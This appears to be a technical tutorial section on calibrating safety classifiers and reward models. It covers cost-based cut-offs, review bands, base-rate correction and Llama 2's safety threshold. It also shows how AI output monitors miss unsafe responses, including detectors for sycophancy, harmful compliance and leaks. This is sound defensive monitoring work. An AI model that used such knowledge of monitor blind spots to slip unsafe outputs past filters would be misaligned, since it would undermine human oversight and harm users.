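Suppose a classifier gives a response a calibrated probability p of being unsafe. Flagging it is a mistake if it is safe, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. Letting it pass is a mistake if it is unsafe, so the expected cost of passing it is p × the cost of a miss. Flagging is cheaper when

p > false-alarm cost / (false-alarm cost + miss cost).

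If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. In log-odds, the threshold is the logarithm of how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss, ln(1/9) = −2.2.

This threshold applies to the true risk, but the software compares the cut-off with the model's output, which matches the true risk only if it is calibrated. Suppose the classifier's scores are too large in magnitude by a factor of T = 3.64, the temperature fitted to a reward model in the section on recalibration. An uncorrected probability of 0.1 corresponds to a score of −2.2, and dividing by 3.64 gives −0.60, a true risk of 35%. A cut-off of 0.1 therefore wrongly passes every response with a true risk between 10% and 35%. At a risk of 30%, the expected loss from passing a response is 2.7 times the loss from a false alarm, compared with 0.7 times for flagging it.

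The error grows as the costs become more unequal:

| Cost of a miss (false alarm = 1) | Right threshold | True risk at that uncorrected cut-off | Correct cut-off on the raw score | The same as an uncorrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 43% | −4.0 | 0.018 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 35% | −8.0 | 0.0003 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 22% | −16.7 | 0.00000005 |

The row with equal costs is the exception because temperature scaling doesn't change a score of 50%. A classifier whose 50% point was misplaced would be wrong in that row too.

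### Review bands

Many systems act automatically on clear cases and send uncertain ones to a person. If a review costs c and always gives the right answer, it is worthwhile when c is less than the expected cost of both passing and flagging the response. That gives a band:

c / miss cost < p < 1 − c / false-alarm cost.

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad and a review is a fifth as bad as either, the review band runs from 0.2 to 0.8. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm and a review is half as bad as a false alarm, the band runs from 0.06 to 0.5.

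When scores are inflated by a factor of 3.64, an uncorrected band of 0.2 to 0.8 covers true risks of only about 0.41 to 0.59. To cover true risks of 0.2 to 0.8, the band must run from raw scores of −5.0 to 5.0, equivalent to uncorrected probabilities of 0.006 to 0.994. A small review queue can therefore be a sign that the scores are overconfident.

Widening the band doesn't always help. The invented classifier from the section on confidence plots gave 44 of its 1,000 responses a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. Reviewing those 44 would correct 15 of its 66 errors. Another 47 errors are among the most extreme scores, where the error rate is about 5% at almost every score. A band of 0.2 to 0.8 on calibrated probabilities would not include them, and they can only be found by checking a random sample of the confident decisions.

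### The misleading plateau

Moving the cut-off across an almost empty middle affects few cases. The same 1,000 responses, 510 of them unsafe, give these results:

| Cut-off | Flagged | Missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost if a miss counts as 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 540 | 23 | 53 | 92.4% | 260 |
| 0.5 | 510 | 33 | 33 | 93.4% | 330 |
| 0.9 | 480 | 54 | 24 | 92.2% | 510 |

Accuracy changes by about one percentage point across the cut-offs, but the cost nearly doubles between the first row and the last, because each cut-off trades misses for false alarms at a different rate.

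The right cut-off may also be outside the plateau in the middle. Suppose the operator can tolerate false alarms on at most 1% of safe responses, which is four of the 490 here. Even a cut-off of 0.999 produces 12, so the cut-off has to be higher, inside the top group, where a 16-bit file would show every probability as exactly 1. The raw scores make such a cut-off possible, but if the 12 false alarms are spread evenly through the top group, reducing them to four means missing about two thirds of the unsafe responses there. The filter would then catch only about 17% of all unsafe responses.

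Low scores have the same problem. If a miss is as bad as 99 false alarms, the threshold is 0.01, and a naive cut-off of 0.01 would pass 420 responses, 19 of them unsafe. Passing all 420 would be as bad as 1,881 false alarms, while flagging them all would cause only 401. With this weighting, no score from the classifier is low enough to pass a response safely.

### Base rates

A classifier is often tested on data with equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases and then used on traffic where unsafe cases are rare. Suppose that unsafe cases look the same in both settings, as do safe ones, and only the mix differs. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two base rates, also written as odds:

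odds in use = odds in test × (base-rate odds in use / base-rate odds in test).

A probability of 0.99 is odds of 99 to 1. The base-rate odds are 1 on balanced data and 1/99 where 1% of cases are positive. Multiplying 99 by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old, 1/99, gives corrected odds of 1, so a probability of 0.99 on balanced data becomes 0.5 where 1% of cases are positive.

| Calibrated on balanced data | 10% positive | 1% positive | 0.1% positive |
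|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

In log-odds the correction is a constant added to every score, here −4.6 for a base rate of 1%. It applies to calibrated scores, so the temperature comes first. To flag cases with a true risk above 0.1 in such traffic, a classifier with scores inflated by 3.64 needs a cut-off of

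3.64 × (−2.2 + 4.6) = 8.7,

which is an uncorrected probability of 0.9998. A miss still costs nine false alarms in this example, yet the right cut-off is far above 0.5 because unsafe cases are so rare.

The correction also shows when a classifier isn't good enough. In the highest-scoring group of the invented example, 268 of 280 responses were unsafe. If 1% of responses in traffic were unsafe, only about 18% of those with scores this high would be unsafe.

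Randomly ordered preference pairs don't need this correction, since each response is the preferred one half the time by construction.

### Llama 2's safety cut-off

When training Llama 2 with reinforcement learning, Touvron and colleagues (2023) took each response's reward from one of two models. They used the safety model if they had tagged the prompt as likely to elicit unsafe responses, or if the response's safety score, converted to a probability, was below 0.15. Otherwise they used the helpfulness model.

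On Meta's safety test set, the cut-off had a precision of 0.89 (89% of the responses below it were unsafe) and a recall of 0.55 (it caught 55% of the unsafe responses). If the scores were calibrated, a safety probability of 0.15 would mean a 0.85 risk that the response was unsafe, and the cost rule would justify that threshold only if a false alarm were 5.7 times as bad as a miss. That weighting would be odd for a filter that protects users, but here a miss only meant that the helpfulness model supplied the reward, and the tagged prompts went to the safety model anyway.

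The precision depends heavily on the share of unsafe responses in the test data. In Meta's safety data, 18% of the pairs had one unsafe response and 35% had two, so about 44% of all responses were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, the cut-off flagged about 5% of safe responses. In traffic with 1% unsafe responses, the same cut-off would have a precision of about 9%.

Adding a loss term for the absolute label raised the safety model's recall at a cut-off of 0.5 from 73.0% to 90.4%. The model with this term was 64.5% accurate on the safety test pairs, the same as the final safety model, so they are probably the same model. If so, about 35% of the unsafe responses scored between 0.15 and 0.5. This model had no plateau on the unsafe side, and the choice of cut-off mattered a great deal.

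### Thresholds fitted on ten labels

Jev is a commercial model from TypeSafe that answers typed questions with probabilities instead of text. Guo, Deng and colleagues (*Just Ask Jev*, 2026) tested it as a detector of failures such as flattering the user's mistaken beliefs, complying with harmful requests and leaking private information. For each of 31 benchmarks, they asked Jev one general yes-or-no question about whether the failure had occurred and used its probability of "yes" as the score.

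Jev ranked the cases well, with a median AUROC of 0.886. Its median ECE was 0.168, but part of this is sampling noise, because with ten bins and a few hundred cases, even perfectly calibrated probabilities give an ECE above zero. Guo and colleagues estimated the noise by repeatedly drawing artificial labels from Jev's own probabilities, which gave a median ECE of 0.074. The observed ECE was significantly higher than the simulated ECE on 24 of the 31 benchmarks.

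With all benchmarks pooled, the ECE was only 0.047, because overestimates on some benchmarks cancelled underestimates on others. Within a benchmark, Jev's average probability typically differed from the true share of failures by about 12 percentage points. This is mostly a base-rate problem, not polarisation. In a typical benchmark, only 9% of the yes-or-no probabilities were below 0.05 or above 0.95, and the probabilities overall tended to be too close to the middle. When the same questions offered "yes", "no" and "undetermined", the probabilities became too extreme, corresponding to a temperature of about 2.2 on the pooled data. The answer format can therefore determine whether a model's scores need to be made less or more extreme.

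Guo and colleagues then chose a cut-off for each benchmark using ten random labelled cases and tested it on the rest. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The table gives medians:

| Source of the benchmark's labels | Benchmarks | F1 at 0.5 | F1 with ten labels | F1 if everything is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validated | 8 | 0.721 | 0.684 | 0.536 |
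| Language model as judge, not validated | 16 | 0.767 | 0.819 | 0.595 |
| Fixed rule, not validated | 4 | 0.535 | 0.829 | 0.597 |
| Known fault in the labels | 3 | 0.640 | 0.827 | 0.826 |
| All | 31 | 0.706 | 0.793 | 0.568 |

The fitted cut-offs produced a large overall gain, but they made results worse on the benchmarks with the most trustworthy labels, where the median change was a loss of 0.025. In the row with faulty labels, they did no better than flagging every case. The largest real gain was on the four rule-based benchmarks, where Jev ranked cases very well but rarely gave a probability above 0.5.

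Ten labels are also very few. If 12% of cases are failures, a random sample of ten will contain none 28% of the time. F1 counts a miss and a false alarm equally and ignores safe cases that the detector correctly passes, so the cut-off with the best F1 generally isn't the one that minimises the combined harm from misses and false alarms.

Guo and colleagues also tried to correct the base rate without labels. They started from an assumed share of failures, adjusted every probability to it, took the average of the adjusted probabilities as the new share, and repeated this until the share settled. This lowered the median F1 from 0.706 to 0.690 or 0.571, depending on the starting assumptions. The method relies on the scores being calibrated for some base rate, which evidently wasn't true of Jev on individual benchmarks.

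Sending uncertain cases to review worked better. The median accuracy was 79.3% over all decisions and 93.3% over the half with scores furthest from 0.5. The exception was social bias, where Jev's most confident decisions were all wrong because the general question didn't describe the difference between two texts that the labels depended on.

### Cut-offs after selection

You can safely use polarised scores to choose the best of several responses, but not to apply a cut-off to the winner afterwards. In *StartLux-Decision*, Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) used a 9-billion-parameter model to check answers. When the model gave a single answer a confidence of 80% to 90%, the answer was correct 92% of the time. When it picked the highest-scoring of 32 answers, winners in the same range were correct only 78% of the time.

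The highest of many scores is more likely to be an overestimate than a typical score is. Suppose a filter wrongly passes 1% of bad responses, and all 32 responses to a hard prompt are bad. If the filter's errors are independent, there is a 28% chance (1 − 0.99^32) that at least one passes and the developer uses a bad response.

After recalibrating on single answers, Zhuang and colleagues still found overconfidence among the selected answers in 111 of 113 combinations of generator and checker. When they instead fitted the calibration map to the selected answers and included information about the selection, the gap between confidence and accuracy was at most 2.7 percentage points across 184 settings. These are the developers' own results for their own models, but the basic effect follows from the arithmetic above. A cut-off should be set on the output of the whole system, after any selection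 or routing.

### Rewards for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has no cut-off, but you still have to decide how much weight to give a difference in score. At the ideal optimum, a reward difference d multiplies the odds between two responses by e^(d/β). If the scores are inflated by a factor of 3.64, using them unchanged has the same effect as dividing β by 3.64.

**Whitening** subtracts the mean of the scores from each score and divides by their standard deviation. Touvron and colleagues undid the sigmoid with the log-odds function, then whitened the result. They found whitening important for stability and for balancing the reward against the KL penalty, which is weighted by β. Whitening cancels any constant scale factor, so scores divided by 3.64 give the same result as the originals. A given β therefore has a similar effect across reward models.

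Whitening doesn't change the shape of the distribution. If half the scores in a batch are near −6 and half near 6, whitening moves them to about −1 and 1, so there are still two groups. A difference of 0.5 within the upper group shrinks to about 0.08, so the policy learns mostly to move from the lower group to the upper one.

Whitening a batch with many prompts doesn't remove the prompts' offsets either. In the earlier example, with mathematics responses around −8 and writing responses around 6, the standard deviation was 1 within a prompt and 7.1 overall. Whitening reduces the standard deviation within a prompt to 0.14. Methods such as GRPO avoid this by normalising the scores for each prompt separately.

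**The log-sigmoid transformation** comes from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They start from the aim that the policy should write responses in proportion to how likely the old policy was to write them and how likely they are to be good. Setting the reward u to the logarithm of the probability that y is good achieves this, because the optimal policy, π_ref(y) × e^(u(y)/β) up to a constant, then becomes π_ref(y) × P(good)^(1/β). They then define a good response as one that people would prefer to a reference response for the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that probability is σ(r − r_ref), so the reward becomes

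u = log σ(r − r_ref).

This is the negative of the Bradley-Terry loss, computed against the reference response. An extra point of score adds almost a full point of reward when the response scores far below the reference, but almost nothing when it scores far above.

Suppose people prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, raw scores multiply the odds of the second response relative to the first by 10, and transformed scores multiply them by 1.01. With β = 0.1, the factors are about 10 billion for raw scores and 1.09 for transformed scores. A reward model is unlikely to distinguish 99% from 99.9% reliably, so raw scores change the policy most in response to the least reliable score differences.

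Subtracting r_ref is essential because the zero point of a pairwise reward model is arbitrary. Adding 20 to both scores in the pair with scores of −12 and −14 gives 8 and 6, and the model's preference stays the same. Without a reference, however, the difference between the two responses after the log-sigmoid would be 2.0 for the original scores and 0.002 for the shifted ones.

For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the starting policy and used the score at the 85th percentile.

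Unlike whitening, this transformation is sensitive to inflated scores. With calibrated scores, an improvement one point below the reference counts 2.7 times as much as an improvement one point above it. If the scores are inflated by a factor of 3.64, the ratio for the same two responses rises to e^3.64, or about 38, and the smooth bend becomes almost a hard threshold. The scores should therefore be divided by the temperature before they are transformed.

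The transformation also makes sums more meaningful, as in this example:

| Response | P(beats the helpfulness reference) | P(beats the harmlessness reference) | Sum of raw margins | Product of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.4 | 0.81 |
| Second | 0.45 | 0.99 | 4.4 | 0.45 |

The raw sums are equal because a very high score on one quality makes up for a poor score on the other. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the transformed sum favours the first response by a factor of 1.8 (with β = 1). The product is the probability that a response is good in both respects, if the two judgements are independent given the prompt and response.

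In the paper's experiments, the transformed sum did better than the raw sum at every KL penalty strength, according to a judge not used in training. With raw rewards, results also got worse once the policy moved far from its starting point. The reward models had only 220 million parameters, so the size of the benefit for current models is uncertain.

**Win rates** are a third option. Balashankar and colleagues replace each response's score with the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that it outscores, and optimise that share. This removes the offset, the scale and the two groups. The rewards lie between 0 and 1, so at β = 0.1 the odds between two responses can't change by more than a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. But ranks don't reflect the size of differences, so if all the reference responses are equally good, tiny accidental differences between their scores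 still spread the rewards from 0 to 1.

| Treatment | Offset between prompts | Inflated scale | Two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitening over a batch | Stays | Removed | Stay |
| Log-sigmoid with a reference | Removed | Stays | Upper part flattened |
| Win rate against reference responses | Removed | Removed | Removed |

For polarised scores from a reasonably accurate model, log-sigmoid after temperature scaling is the best justified of the three, because it keeps the meaning of the probabilities. Win rates are a good alternative when there are no labels to fit a temperature.

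### Choosing and monitoring a cut-off

1. **Decide the costs.** Estimate how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, and what a review costs. A rough ratio is enough, since going from 9 to 12 only moves the threshold from 0.10 to 0.08.
2. **Label cases from the system's final output.** If positives are rare, a random sample contains too few of them. It is better to sample each range of scores separately, with extra cases near the likely cut-off, and then weight each case by its range's share of real traffic.
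3. **Calculate the cut-off on the raw score.** With a fitted map σ(az + b), and d for the log-odds of the base rate in use minus the log-odds of the base rate in the fitting data, the cut-off is

   z = (log(false-alarm cost / miss cost) − b − d) / a.

If the weighted sample already has the base rate of real traffic, d is 0.
4. **Check the result by counting.** On labelled cases not used in the fit, compare the total loss at this cut-off, at a few on either side, when flagging everything and when flagging nothing. If either of the last two gives the lowest total, the scorer isn't accurate enough for this use.
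5. **Store the cut-off as a raw score,** together with the versions of the model and its prompt.
6. **Watch the share of flagged cases,** which needs no labels. If a system handles 10,000 responses a day and normally flags 2%, the daily count should stay between about 170 and 230. A lasting change means that either the traffic or the scores have shifted, and you need new labels to tell which.
7. **Label some of the cases that pass.** This is the only way to find misses. Suppose about 100 responses a day are unsafe in the same system. Finding no unsafe ones among 300 random passed responses shows only that fewer than 1% are unsafe. That could still be 98 a day, which would mean the filter catches almost nothing. After 30 such days without a miss, the bound falls to about three a day.
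8. **Refit after any change** to the scorer, the policy, the mix of prompts or the way the system selects responses.
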